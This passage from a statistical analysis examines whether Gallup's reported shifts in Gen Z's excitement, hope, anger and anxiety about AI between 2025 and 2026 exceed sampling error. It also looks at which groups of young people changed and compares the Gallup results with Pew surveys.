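The limit is tighter for anger. Even if no students were angry in 2025, about 35% of adults would have had to be angry to produce the overall 22%. A 6-point shift in the sample from students to adults would then add only about two points to the overall figure. The next table shows the largest effect the shift could have on the figure for each feeling. For excitement and hope, this assumes that no adults felt excited or hopeful, which is absurd, so the real effect must be smaller.

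| Feeling | 2025 survey | Most extreme result of a change in the mix | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | 36% | 30% | 22% |
| Hopeful | 27% | 22% to 23% | 18% |
| Angry | 22% | 24% | 31% |
| Anxious | 41% | 43% (using the published gap) | 42% |

A change in the mix of students and adults surveyed therefore cannot by itself explain the 14-point fall in excitement or the nine-point changes in hope and anger. If the two groups' answers differed by a more realistic 30 to 40 points, the change in mix would account for about two points of each shift.

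The calculation assumes that people feel the same as other adults as soon as they leave school. It also ignores ageing within each group. A 15-year-old may lose interest in AI at 16 without leaving school, and a 22-year-old may become angrier after graduating from college. If people of each age felt the same in 2026 as people of that age had in 2025, ages 14 to 28 would cancel out, because they appear in both surveys. The only difference would be that 29-year-olds had replaced 13-year-olds, who were about one-sixteenth of the sample. Even if every 13-year-old was excited about AI and no 29-year-old was, the share of people who were excited would fall by only about 6 points. This limit applies however feelings change with age.

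So excitement, hope and anger could have changed this much only if people of a given age answered differently in 2026 from people of the same age in 2025, or if the samples differed in some other way. The 6-point limit holds only if the weighting gives each age its proper share in both years and the birth years are similar in size.

The student share may not have fallen. Before weighting, students made up 42% of respondents in both years. The weighted share for 2026 can be roughly estimated from weekly AI use, which was 56% among students, 48% among adults and 51% overall. These figures imply that students were again about 37%, but the student and adult figures are so close that rounding leaves a range from 25% to 50%, which includes the expected 31%. If the share did stay the same, none of the change in feelings was due to school leavers altering the mix of respondents.

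### Baselines that moved by a point

Some of the 2025 results changed slightly when Gallup reported them again a year later. Gallup originally found that 36% of Gen Z workers saw more risk than benefit in AI at work, but in the 2026 report the 2025 figure is 37%. The Walton Family Foundation used the later figure when it described the rise to 48% as an 11-point increase, which would have been 12 points from the original figure. The 2025 share of students who expected to need AI in their future jobs also changed, from 44% in the first report to 45% in the second.

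Gallup gave no reason for either revision. The chart labels suggest one for the workers' figure, since the 2025 chart describes its respondents as Gen Z adults and the 2026 chart describes them as employed Gen Zers. That difference can't explain the change in the student figure. Gallup may have recalculated its weights, or left the 13-year-olds out of the 2025 figure so that the ages matched, but these are guesses. If a percentage is close to a rounding boundary, a tiny adjustment can move it by a point.

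The figures for feelings show no sign of revision, since the changes Gallup reported exactly match the differences between the percentages it published in the two years.

### Whether the same people answered twice

Some respondents probably took part in both AI surveys. Gallup draws a new sample from its panel for most studies, and members who took part in one can be selected again for the next. To get 2,005 answers from young members at a 40% response rate, Gallup would have had to invite about 5,000 of them, a large number for one age group in a panel of about 100,000 adults. It also surveyed Gen Z through the panel in May 2025 (3,793 respondents) and December 2025 (2,436 respondents). Young members leave the panel quickly and others take their place, which would limit the overlap.

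Gallup did not report how many people took both surveys, and it compared only the totals. Repeat respondents would not make the comparison invalid, and surveying the same people twice usually measures change more precisely than surveying two separate groups. If Gallup matched the answers of people who took both surveys, it could also see whether those who lost their excitement were the ones who became angry.

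## Whether the changes are larger than sampling error

Two surveys of Gen Z would give slightly different percentages even if nobody's feelings had changed, because each reaches only a few thousand people, selected partly by chance. In its 2026 report, Gallup described feelings as significantly more negative on three of the four emotions, and anxiety as steady. It published a margin of error for each survey but not for the changes between them. The calculations below, which are not Gallup's, use the survey margins to work out margins for the changes.

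### Margin of sampling error and design effect

The margin of sampling error is the range around a survey percentage that allows for chance in who was sampled. For all respondents, it was ±2.4 percentage points in 2025 and ±3.6 points in 2026, both at the 95% confidence level. This means that if Gallup repeated the 2026 survey many times with new samples, about 95% of the results would fall within 3.6 points of the figure it would get by asking everyone in Gen Z.

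For a simple random sample, in which everyone has the same chance of selection and counts equally, the formula is:

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here *p* is the percentage as a decimal, *n* is the number of respondents, and 1.96 is the multiplier for 95% confidence. Franklin (2002) explains in *The ‘Margin of Error’ for Differences in Polls* that pollsters usually publish the margin for 50%, where it is widest. For the 22% who were excited in 2026, the margin is about ±3.0 points instead of ±3.6.

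The formula gives a margin of error of only ±1.7 points for Gallup's 2025 sample size and ±2.5 for its 2026 sample size. Gallup's published margins are wider because they include the design effect, the factor by which weighting and sample design increase the variance of an estimate. Variance is the square of the standard error, which measures the typical size of the chance error. Weighting corrects the balance of a sample but makes estimates less precise, because it can give a few people's answers a lot of weight.

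Suppose that 800 of 1,000 respondents have a weight of 0.5 each and the other 200 have a weight of 3 each. The weights add up to 1,000, but the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights, is 1,000² / 2,000, or 500. The design effect is 2, and the survey is only as precise as a simple random sample of 500.

Working backward from Gallup's margins of error gives each year's effective sample size. For 2025, it is 0.25 × (1.96 / 0.024)², or about 1,670.

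| | 2025 survey | 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 3,465 | 1,572 |
| Margin for a simple random sample | ±1.7 points | ±2.5 points |
| Published margin | ±2.4 points | ±3.6 points |
| Effective sample size | about 1,670 | about 740 |
| Design effect | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Design effects just over 2 are substantial but not unusual. ABC News' *Sampling Error* (2008) reports an average design effect of 1.42 for a series of the network's telephone polls and one of 2.25 for exit polls. Gallup's two surveys had similar design effects, which suggests that the second did not need heavier weighting than the first.

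### Why a change has a larger margin than either survey

A change between two surveys contains the chance error of both. The 2025 sample may have been slightly too excited about AI and the 2026 sample slightly too unexcited, which would exaggerate the fall. But two large errors in opposite directions are unlikely to happen together, so adding the margins (2.4 + 3.6 = 6.0 points) would overstate the uncertainty. For independent samples, statisticians add the variances and take the square root:

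standard error of the change = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

The subscripts stand for the two surveys, and *n* should be the effective sample size so that the result includes the design effect. Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives the 95% margin of error. For percentages near 50%, Gallup's two margins combine to √(2.4² + 3.6²), or about 4.3 points. Franklin notes that if two polls have the same margin, the margin for the change between them is 1.41 times as large.

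The two surveys' ranges can overlap even when the change between them is statistically significant. If weekly AI use had risen from 47% to 52%, the ranges would have been 44.6% to 49.4% and 48.4% to 55.6%. These overlap, but the five-point change is larger than the 4.3-point margin of error for the change. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Understanding Error and Determining Statistical Significance* (2019) advises against relying on overlap for this reason. Ranges that don't overlap indicate a significant difference, according to Pew Research Center's *Understanding error bars in charts* (2025).

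### The four feelings

Excitement fell from 36% to 22%. The calculation for that change is:

1. For 2025, 0.36 × 0.64 / 1,667 = 0.000138.
2. For 2026, 0.22 × 0.78 / 741 = 0.000232.
3. The sum is 0.000370, and its square root is 0.0192, so the standard error is 1.92 points.
4. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±3.8 points.

The true fall in excitement was therefore probably between about 10 and 18 points. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

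| Feeling | Change | 95% margin | Likely range of the true change | Change divided by its standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited | −14 points | ±3.8 | −17.8 to −10.2 | 7.3 |
| Hopeful | −9 points | ±3.5 | −12.5 to −5.5 | 5.1 |
| Angry | +9 points | ±3.9 | +5.1 to +12.9 | 4.5 |
| Anxious | +1 point | ±4.3 | −3.3 to +5.3 | 0.5 |

A change is statistically significant at the 95% level if the value in the last column is above 1.96. The values for excitement, hope and anger are far above that. If anger had not changed, fewer than one in 10,000 pairs of samples like these would differ by nine points or more. The size of each change is much less certain than its direction. For example, anger may have risen by anywhere from five to nearly 13 points.

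Gallup's Zach Hrynowski told CBS News that swings of seven to ten points in a year were "not just noise in the numbers". He is right for the whole sample, where any change of more than about 4.3 points is significant. By the same test, the seven-point fall in concern about critical thinking was also significant, although Gallup said it was not. Gallup may have tested something other than the published totals, such as the full spread of answers, or it may have described the result incorrectly.

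Gallup also reported a five-point increase in the share of K-12 students who expect to need AI skills for further study. The published margins of error for students alone are ±3.3 points in 2025 and ±5.4 in 2026, which give a margin of about ±6.3 points for the change. The increase is smaller than that margin, so it could easily be chance.

### What "steady" anxiety means

The one-point rise in anxiety, from 41% to 42%, is well within the margin of error for the change. Gallup's data are consistent with anything from a fall of about three points to a rise of about five, so "steady" means only that Gallup detected no change. If anxiety had risen by four points, a pair of surveys this size would have found a statistically significant increase less than half the time.

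Several news reports nevertheless described anxiety as growing. Walsh's Education Week article opened by saying that both anger and anxiety over AI were increasing. The Up and Up, citing the Gallup data, said that teens and young adults feel more anxious as AI becomes more pervasive. Anxiety may have grown a little, but these surveys give no good evidence that it did. CBS News, however, called the 42% unchanged from 2025, which is a fair summary of the evidence even though the two published percentages differ.

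Anger very probably rose more than anxiety. This needs its own test because one change can be significant and another not without the difference between them being significant. Anger rose nine points and anxiety one, a gap of eight points. The same people answered both questions, so the margin of error for that gap depends on how many were both angry and anxious. Franklin's formula for comparing two answers within one poll assumes that nobody gave both. Applied to both years, it gives a margin of about ±7.1 points. The true margin is smaller because many people did give both answers. It is about ±4.5 points if nearly three-quarters of angry respondents were also anxious in each year, as the 2025 figures suggest.

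### Whether weekly use grew

The share of Gen Z using AI at least weekly rose from 47% to 51%. The margin of error for this change is ±4.3 points, so the true change was probably between a fall of 0.3 points and a rise of 8.3. Gallup describes use as statistically similar to 2025, which is narrowly correct at the 95% level.

The data don't establish that growth was slow, although both the Walton Family Foundation and K-12 Dive, a trade publication for schools, treated the four-point increase that way. The increase may be due to chance, and if it is real, it could be as large as eight points in a year, which would not be slow. Showing that growth slowed down would also take at least three measurements, because a slowdown is a change in the rate of growth, and the foundation compared only two.

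Gallup's phrase "a steady 51%" has the opposite problem, because a rise is more likely than a fall on these figures. If use had not changed, a difference of four points or more in either direction would occur about 7% of the time. That is above the usual 5% cutoff for significance, but the cutoff is only a convention. The Census Bureau publishes margins at the 90% level, where the margin for this change would be ±3.6 points and the increase would be significant. The increase would also have been significant at the 95% level if Gallup had surveyed as many people in 2026 as in 2025, because the margin would have been about ±3.4 points.

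Hrynowski told Axios that the plateau in use reflected a reluctant acceptance that AI is here to stay. His interpretation doesn't depend on whether the four-point difference is a real increase, since people could accept AI reluctantly while using it the same amount or slightly more. The figures do make a fall in use unlikely.

### Rounding, repeated testing and repeat respondents

Because of rounding, a published change can be off by up to a point. Even if rounding exaggerated the changes by that much, excitement fell by 13 points, hope fell by eight and anger rose by eight, each at least about twice its margin of error. Rounding matters more for weekly use, because the unrounded increase could be anything from three to five points, and five would be significant. According to *Instructions for Applying Statistical Testing to ACS 1-Year Data*, a guide to the Census Bureau's American Community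 Survey, tests that readers do with rounded margins may not match official results because of the rounding. Gallup has the unrounded figures, so its own test of weekly use is more reliable than one based on the published percentages.

Testing several questions raises the chance that at least one will appear significant when nothing has changed. With four independent tests at the 95% level, that chance is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. Fortune (2018) mislabeled this 19% probability as a poll's possible total margin of sampling error, which is measured in percentage points.

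A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% risk of a false positive by the number of tests. For four feelings, this raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.50, so anger would have to change by 4.9 points instead of 3.9 to count as significant. Gallup asked many more questions and wrote about the more striking results, so a stricter correction might be fairer. But even with 500 tests, the threshold for anger would be only about 7.7 points. The changes in excitement, hope and anger are too large to be explained by Gallup picking out chance results from a long questionnaire.

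The formula for the standard error assumes independent samples, so it doesn't account for the extra precision from people who probably answered both surveys. Those who gave the same answer twice add no chance error to the change. The Census Bureau adjusts for overlap in its own data by multiplying the standard error by √(1 − *C*), where *C* is the fraction of the data that the two estimates share. This adjustment applies when the same answers count in both periods. Gallup's repeat respondents answered again a year later, and some will have changed their minds, so the overlap would reduce the standard error by less.

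For example, suppose half of the 2026 respondents had also answered in 2025, with a correlation of 0.6 between their two answers. The margin would shrink from ±3.8 to about ±3.4 points for excitement, and from ±4.3 to ±3.9 for weekly use, just enough to make the four-point increase in weekly use significant. The overlap and the correlation are both guesses, but the example shows how close the result for weekly use is to the threshold for significance. For excitement, hope and anger, ignoring the overlap only makes the test stricter.

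### What no margin of error covers

Sampling error is the one kind of error that pollsters can readily calculate. The margins of error don't account for the effect of adding curiosity to the list of feelings, parents who refused to let their teenagers take part, or the changed mix of students and adults.

Careless answers are another source of error. In Raynes's *Monitoring Data Quality in Probability-Based Internet Panels*, Gallup tested its own panel by checking a fall 2025 survey of 2,220 adults for 20 warning signs, including rushing and choosing the same answer repeatedly. Adults aged 18 to 29 showed the most signs, with an average of 1.1 each. But seven ways of combining the signs flagged only about 2% of all respondents as a possible concern. Carelessness on that scale could not produce a nine-point change, even if it had been absent in one of the two years.

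Election polls give some idea of how large the total error can be, because they can be checked against actual results. Morris's *Polling Uncertainty, Explained* compared 10,443 polls from 1998 to 2025 with the election results and found that real errors were roughly double what the margins implied. About 23% of the polls missed by more than their margin, instead of the expected 5%. Doubling the margins for Gallup's changes gives ±7.5 points for excitement, ±7.0 for hope and ±7.8 for anger. All three changes still exceed these wider margins, although those in hope and anger do so fairly narrowly.

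Doubling Gallup's margins is probably too strict. Morris calculated the margins from sample size alone, while Gallup's already include the design effect. Some error in election polls comes from voters who decide late and from guesses about who will vote, neither of which applies to a survey of feelings. As with acquiescence, any error that is the same in both years largely cancels out when the years are compared.

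### What two surveys can show about a trend

A real difference between two surveys may not be a trend, because excitement could have dropped suddenly just before the second survey rather than fallen steadily all year. It also cannot keep falling by 14 points a year for long, since it would go from 22% to 8% after one year and below zero after two.

Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error* advises waiting to see whether a surprising result appears again in later surveys. It adds that several polls moving gradually in one direction can be good evidence of a trend, even when each step is within the margin of error. Later surveys would help most in interpreting the results on anxiety and weekly use. If both rose by a few points again in 2027, the small increases of 2026 would look much less like chance. Longer series already exist for other questions about AI. One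 of them, reported in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026), shows rising concern among young adults.

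## Which young people changed

In 2026, young people who used AI every day were 11 times as likely to be excited about it as those who never used it, and less than a third as likely to be angry about it.

| "Artificial intelligence makes me ..." | Daily users, 2025 | Daily users, 2026 | Non-users, 2025 | Non-users, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | not asked | 69% | not asked | 28% |
| Excited | 62%* | 44% | 10% | 4% |
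| Hopeful | 49%* | 38% | not published | 2% |
| Anxious | 29% | 28% | 55% | 60% |
| Angry | not published | 18% | not published | 59% |

The figures come from Gallup's 2025 and 2026 reports, except for the two marked with an asterisk. Gallup published only the size of the fall for those two, so the 2025 level is the 2026 percentage plus that fall. Gallup did not make the other calculations in this section either.

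Daily users and non-users were each divided in 2026. Fewer than half of daily users were excited about AI, and about four in ten non-users did not agree that it made them angry.

### Excitement fell at every level of use

Among daily AI users, excitement fell by 18 percentage points between the surveys and hope fell by 11. The surveys included only about 660 daily users in 2025 and 350 in 2026, estimated from the published shares and sample sizes. If weighting affected daily users as much as everyone else, the margin of error for their 2026 percentages was up to ±7.7 points, compared with ±3.6 for the full sample.

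The margin of error for the change in daily users' excitement was about ±9.3 points, so their excitement probably fell by between 9 and 27 points. The margin for hope was about the same, so their hope probably fell by between 2 and 20 points. The fall in excitement is therefore well established. The fall in hope is significant at the 95% level, but it would not pass a stricter test that accounts for checking four feelings at once.

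The share of non-users who felt excited about AI also fell, from 10% to 4%. That drop is slightly larger than its margin of error of about ±4.5 points, although the formula for the margin is only approximate for percentages this close to zero.

Most of Gen Z falls between these extremes, using AI weekly, monthly or every few months. This middle group made up about 60% of Gen Z in both years, and the published totals allow an estimate of its excitement. If *x* is the group's agree share in 2025:

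(0.19 × 62) + (0.21 × 10) + 0.60*x* = 36

This gives about 37% for 2025 and, by the same method, about 19% for 2026. Excitement in the middle group therefore fell by about 18 points, as much as it did among daily users. Because the middle group is so large, it accounts for ten or eleven of the 14 points by which excitement fell across Gen Z. Daily users account for about two points and non-users for about one.

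The drop in excitement was broad. In 2026, 22% of all Gen Z were excited about AI, a smaller share than the 30% among those who used it no more than monthly in 2025.

In the Fortune article *Gen Z turning its back on AI isn't irrational*, Lichtenberg (2026) concluded from the same survey that young people feel worse about AI the more they engage with it. The 2026 results show the opposite pattern. Daily users were more positive than non-users on all five feelings, if curiosity counts as positive. Lichtenberg also pointed out that daily users' feelings had dropped further than non-users'. This is true of excitement in percentage points. Daily users' excitement fell by 18 points, but non-users' started at 10% and could not have fallen that far. In relative terms, non-users' excitement fell by 60% and daily users' by 29%.

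The group of daily users also included some different people in 2026 than in 2025. If less enthusiastic people had started using AI every day, perhaps because a job required it, average excitement among daily users would have fallen without anyone changing their mind. This could explain part of the drop but hardly all of it. Suppose new daily users were as excited as the middle group had been in 2025, at 37%. They would have to make up about 72% of all daily users to bring the average down from 62% to 44%.

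### Whether daily users became angrier

Gallup's 2026 report is inconsistent about whether daily users became angrier. Gallup described their anxiety and anger as "statistically similar" to the year before in the detailed findings, but wrote in the closing section that negative sentiment was rising "even among frequent users".

The closing remark could still be right if "frequent users" includes weekly users and their anger rose. It could also refer loosely to the loss of excitement and hope, since Gallup's summary lists the drop in excitement as an example of negative emotions intensifying. But a person can lose enthusiasm without becoming angry or anxious, and the detailed results for daily users show only a loss of enthusiasm.

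Gallup's Hrynowski went further in an interview with The 74, saying that the "super user group" was less excited, less hopeful and "more angry" than the year before. Gallup's 2025 report called daily users "superusers", so Hrynowski probably meant them. The percentage who were angry may have risen by less than the margin of error for this change, about ±7 points. In that case, Hrynowski would be right about the two samples, but the survey would not show that daily users in general had become angrier.

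Hrynowski said that Gen Z does not simply divide into people who use AI and love it and people who avoid it and dislike it. The falling excitement among daily users supports this. But there is still a real divide, since non-users were more than three times as likely as daily users to be angry.

### Where the anger was in 2026

Non-users were the group most likely to say they felt angry about AI, but they were not a majority of the angry respondents. Each group's contribution to the overall 31% is its share of the sample multiplied by the share of its members who agreed.

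| Use of AI in 2026 | Share of Gen Z | Share of the group who were angry | Contribution to the 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 22% | 18% | 4 points |
| Weekly, monthly or every few months | 60% | about 26% | 16 points |
| Never | 19% | 59% | 11 points |

The 26% for the middle group is an estimate, calculated by subtracting the other two groups' contributions from the overall 31% and dividing by the middle group's size. Because the published figures are rounded, the true figure could be anywhere from 25% to 28%. About half of the angry members of Gen Z used AI at least occasionally but not every day, and about one in eight used it daily, so nearly two-thirds of them were AI users.

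It is harder to work out who became angrier, because Gallup did not publish anger by frequency of use for 2025. Daily users can't have contributed much. If 18% of them were angry in both years, anger among everyone else rose from about 23% to 35%. Even if anger among daily users rose from 12% to 18%, a change Gallup could have missed in a group this size, they would account for less than two points of the overall nine-point rise.

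The rest of the increase came from the middle group, non-users or both. Gallup found in 2025 that people who used AI less were more likely to feel negative about it, so the middle group was probably at least as likely to be angry as daily users. If at least 18% of the middle group were angry in 2025, no more than about 37% of non-users can have been, because a higher figure would push the overall share above 22%. The share of non-users who were angry would then have risen by at least 22 points, to 59%.

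That would be a dramatic change, but it depends heavily on the 18%. If only 12% of daily users and 12% of the middle group were angry in 2025, then about 60% of non-users could already have been angry, and their anger would not have risen. We can't tell from the published figures which of these is closer to the truth. People may also have moved between groups. Someone in the middle group who became angry about AI and stopped using it would have become a non-user.

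### Whether using AI makes people like it

Gallup calls frequency of use the strongest predictor of positive feelings about AI, but that doesn't show that use causes those feelings. People may come to like AI by using it, but people who already dislike it may also avoid it. Someone who objects to AI's use of water or artists' work has a reason both to feel angry and to avoid AI, and using it more might not improve how they feel.

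A third factor could also affect both use and feelings. A student whose friends all enjoy AI may use it more and feel better about it, without either causing the other. In its 2025 report, Gallup described a related result, that frequent users see more benefits in AI, but left open whether people used AI more because they expected benefits or saw benefits because they used it more.

The best way to separate these explanations is a randomized experiment. Researchers would randomly assign some people to use AI and others not to, then compare how the two groups feel. People's earlier opinions should be about the same in both groups because chance decides who uses AI.

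*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes a short experiment of this kind. In April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots, some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, and the others did not. The conversation made people less afraid of the chatbot and more likely to enjoy it. It also reduced their fear of AI in familiar areas such as medicine, but did not change their hope about what AI could do for society.

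Other experiments found broader effects. *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) studied 1,041 working-age adults in the United Kingdom and found that trying generative AI improved their attitudes to it without making them feel more at risk. *Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025) gave participants three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT in a laboratory. Using it made them more accepting of AI, especially if they explored it with guidance rather than using it to get something done. Some of that acceptance came with uncritical beliefs about what AI would be able to do.

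So using AI probably does make people like it somewhat more, and the link in Gallup's data probably isn't entirely due to people who dislike AI avoiding it. But an hour with a chatbot is very different from a year of using one for homework or at work. The experiments can't show how much of the 40-point gap in excitement between daily users and non-users comes from use itself, and Schmidt and colleagues' result for hope is a reason to doubt that use accounts for most of the gap in hope.

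In a closer test, researchers would recruit several thousand young people who rarely use AI, offer a random half of them free access and regular lessons for a school year, and ask both halves Gallup's questions before and after. They would have to compare everyone who received the offer, including those who ignored it, with everyone who did not. Comparing only the people who accepted would bring back the original problem, because those people were probably already open to AI.

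A cheaper alternative is to follow the same people over time and see whether their feelings or their use of AI changes first. Gallup could do this with anyone who answered both surveys. This would provide weaker evidence than an experiment, because a third factor, such as a new job, could change both.

The same caution applies to the effect of teachers. Hrynowski told Walsh that students become a little less anxious and angry, and more excited and hopeful, when a trusted adult shows them a good way to use AI. Gallup's reports don't break down feelings by whether students had such guidance, and schools that offer it may also differ in other ways. In 2025, according to Gallup, 66% of students in the wealthiest counties said their school had rules on AI, compared with 34% in the poorest. If students in wealthier places have other reasons to feel hopeful about AI, those with guidance would seem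 more hopeful even if the guidance had no effect.

### Age, sex, race and schooling

In 2025, women and White and multiracial members of Gen Z were, like adults, more likely to be anxious than excited about AI. The reverse was true of men and Asian and Black members, as it was of K-12 students. Gallup mostly gave no percentages for these gender and racial groups.

Gallup noted that these patterns partly match differences in AI use. In 2025, 65% of Asian and 52% of Black members of Gen Z used AI at least weekly, compared with 45% of Hispanic and 42% of White members. Men used it more than women (51% and 44%).

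However, how often people used AI can't explain the wide gap in anxiety between students and adults. Students were less anxious (21%) than even daily users (29%), although most students did not use AI every day. The Up and Up's *Gen Z uses AI. But it makes them anxious* reports that 22% of high school students and 21% of middle school students used AI daily, not far above the 17% of adults who did. Something else about being younger or still at school must have kept anxiety low. The newsletter suggests that high school students may have less to worry about.

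For 2026, Gallup published breakdowns by age, sex and race for AI use, but not for feelings about AI. Walsh also noted that the results on feelings did not separate K-12 students from older members of Gen Z. The differences in use between groups were similar to those in 2025. About 60% of Asian and 57% of Black members of Gen Z used AI at least weekly, compared with 52% of Hispanic and 47% of White members. The gap between men (54%) and women (50%) was small enough to be due to chance.

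Feelings by age in 2026 are known only from remarks without figures. Hrynowski told Axios that the oldest members of Gen Z were the angriest, and linked this to the job market. The Up and Up, whose author receives support from the Walton Family Foundation, reported that 14- to 21-year-olds were less anxious about AI than those aged 22 and over. Both remarks fit the 2025 pattern, but neither shows whose feelings had changed, since the oldest may also have been the angriest in 2025.

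Hrynowski also told The 74 about a "working theory" that high school seniors and especially college students were behind the change. Most of them are younger than the group Hrynowski described to Axios as the angriest. Both accounts could be right if the oldest group was already angry and students were catching up, but checking this would require separate figures for each age group in both years.

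Figures by age are available for a related 2026 question, on whether AI designed to complete tasks faster would make learning more difficult. Among Gen Z adults, 83% thought this was very or somewhat likely, compared with 74% of K-12 students. The margin of error for this difference is about ±6 points, so adults were very probably more worried. Men and Black respondents were less concerned than others, which also matches the 2025 pattern for feelings. But this question measured expectations, and someone can expect harm without being angry.

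There is even less evidence on differences by education after high school. In 2025, 45% of Gen Z workers with a bachelor's degree used AI for work at least monthly, compared with 27% of those with only a high school diploma. Gallup did not publish data on how either group felt about AI, so it is unclear whether graduates shared the more positive outlook of frequent users or the greater anxiety of adults.

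Adults make up roughly two-thirds of Gen Z. If only their feelings had changed, their anger would have had to rise by 13 or 14 points and their excitement to fall by about 21 to produce the overall figures. If only students' feelings had changed, their anger would have had to rise by about 27 points and their excitement to fall by about 42. Such a large change would be extraordinary, so a change confined to adults is easier to believe, although nothing Gallup published shows that students were unaffected.

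Figures for smaller groups would be of limited use. A group that made up a tenth of each sample would have had only about 157 members in 2026, and its anger would have had to change by more than ten points for the change to be statistically significant. The 2026 survey was probably large enough to show whether adults changed much more than students, but it was too small to compare changes among, for example, Asian and Black members of Gen Z with confidence.

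## Whether other surveys found the same change

Pew Research Center has asked American adults since 2021 whether the spread of AI makes them feel more excited or more concerned. Its results for adults under 30 moved in the same direction as Gallup's. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 47% in June 2025 to 55% in June 2026, according to Pew's McClain and Park, and the share who were more excited than concerned fell from 14% to 11%. (The calculations below, including every margin of error for a change, are not the pollsters' own.)

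| More concerned than excited | Ages 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% | 37% |
| December 2022 | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% | 38% |
| July–August 2023 | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% | 52% |
| August 2024 | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% | 51% |
| June 2025 | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% | 50% |
| June 2026 | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% | 52% |

Over the same six surveys, the share of under-30s who were more excited than concerned fell from 25% to 11%, with readings of 19%, 17%, 19% and 14% in between. The 2021 figures are less comparable with the rest because Pew worded the question differently that year, first describing AI as computer programs that learn tasks people typically do (Pew Research Center, 2026).

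McClain and Park write that young adults' concern "continues to climb", which is right for the past two years. Concern did not rise between 2023 (42%) and 2024 (39%), but it then rose eight points in each of the next two years. Both of Gallup's surveys fall within that two-year period.

### How firm the one-year change is

Pew's 2025 survey included 761 adults under 30, with a margin of error of ±4.2 points, according to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2025). The 2026 survey was smaller, with 3,488 adults of all ages, down from 5,023 in 2025. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) gives no figure for under-30s, but if their share of respondents was the same as in 2025, there were about 530, with a margin of about ±5 points.

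Together, those two margins give the change a margin of error of about ±6.5 points. The eight-point rise in concern is therefore statistically significant, but the true rise could be from about 1.5 points to more than 14. If concern hadn't changed, about one pair of samples in 60 would show a difference this large. Chance would produce the changes Gallup found in excitement, hope and anger much less often.

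Pew reported results for four age groups, and the rise among under-30s would narrowly fail a significance test that corrected for looking at all four. That correction is arguably too strict, since Gallup had already published its finding about young people in April, which gave a reason to look at them in particular. The three-point fall in the share who were mainly excited is weaker evidence and could easily be chance, because its margin of error is about ±4.3 points.

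The evidence for the two-year change is stronger. If Pew surveyed about as many under-30s in 2024 as in 2025, the 16-point rise in concern is more than twice its margin of error, and the fall in excitement from 19% to 11% is also statistically significant.

### Whether the change is particular to the young

Between June 2025 and June 2026, concern rose by eight points among people under 30 and by three points among both those aged 30 to 49 and those 65 and over. It fell by five points among those aged 50 to 64. One year of data isn't enough to show that concern really rose more among under-30s than among people aged 30 to 49, because the five-point difference between their increases has a margin of error of about ±7.7 points.

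In the two years from August 2024, concern rose by 16 points among under-30s and by four among people aged 30 to 49. It fell by nine points among those aged 50 to 64 and did not change among those 65 and over. Older Americans' concern had risen earlier, mostly between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and then stopped rising.

So the recent rise in concern was particular to young adults, and it brought them close to the level of concern older people already had. In 2024, people aged 65 and over were 20 points more likely than under-30s to be mainly concerned. By 2026 the gap was four points.

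Excitement fell more widely across age groups. Since 2021 the share who were mainly excited has dropped in every one, by 14 points among under-30s, nine among those aged 30 to 49, and five to seven among older people. By 2023 only 4% of those 65 and over were mainly excited, which left little room for a further fall.

Young adults are now more negative than older adults on a different question, how AI will affect society over the next 20 years. *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey that ended on February 23, 2026, the day before Gallup's second survey began. In it, 48% of under-30s expected a negative effect and 14% a positive one, compared with 35% and 15% of people 65 and over. Older people were more often unsure, but that does not account for the difference. Under-30s who expected a negative effect outnumbered those who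 expected a positive one by more than three to one, compared with a little over two to one in each older group.

Among adults under 30, 37% expected AI's effect on them to be negative and 20% expected it to be positive. These figures come from a single survey taken shortly before Gallup's 2026 survey, so they can't show whether young adults had felt better about AI a year earlier.

The same Pew survey also supports Gallup's finding that feelings soured without any fall in use. Two-thirds of under-30s used chatbots, and 31% used them daily. Gottfried and colleagues note that ChatGPT use rose over the past year in every age group except the youngest, where it was already high. The lack of a rise in that group resembles the roughly level use Gallup found, although Pew changed its question about ChatGPT in 2026.

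### What Pew does differently

Gallup asks about each feeling separately, while Pew Research Center asks one question about how "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes people feel and offers three answers: more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew swaps the order of the first two answers for some respondents so that neither benefits from always coming first. Pew's question also covers a slightly different subject, because a person may enjoy using a chatbot and still dislike the spread of AI into other parts of life.

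Getting older might explain part of Gallup's result, but it can't explain Pew's, because Pew compares the same age range each time. The under-30s in Pew's June 2026 survey were born between about mid-1996 and mid-2008, so nearly all of them belonged to Gen Z. Those surveyed a year earlier were born between about mid-1995 and mid-2007.

Replacing one birth year in 12 could instead have affected the result. It would raise the share who were mainly concerned by about eight points at most, if none of the people who turned 30 were mainly concerned and all of the new 18-year-olds were. A more realistic gap of 30 points between the two ages would add two or three points. The replacement may even have lowered the group's concern, since Gallup found in 2025 that K-12 students were much less anxious than Gen Z adults.

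Agreement between Pew and Gallup is stronger evidence than a second Gallup survey with the same result, because a repeat would share the original's weaknesses. The added question about curiosity might again lower the figure for excitement, the respondents would again be a year older, and many of them would still have been recruited through their parents. None of these problems applies to Pew, which had no curiosity question, kept the ages the same and surveyed only adults it had recruited itself. To dismiss both results, a skeptic would need a separate explanation for each, and both errors would have to be in the same direction.

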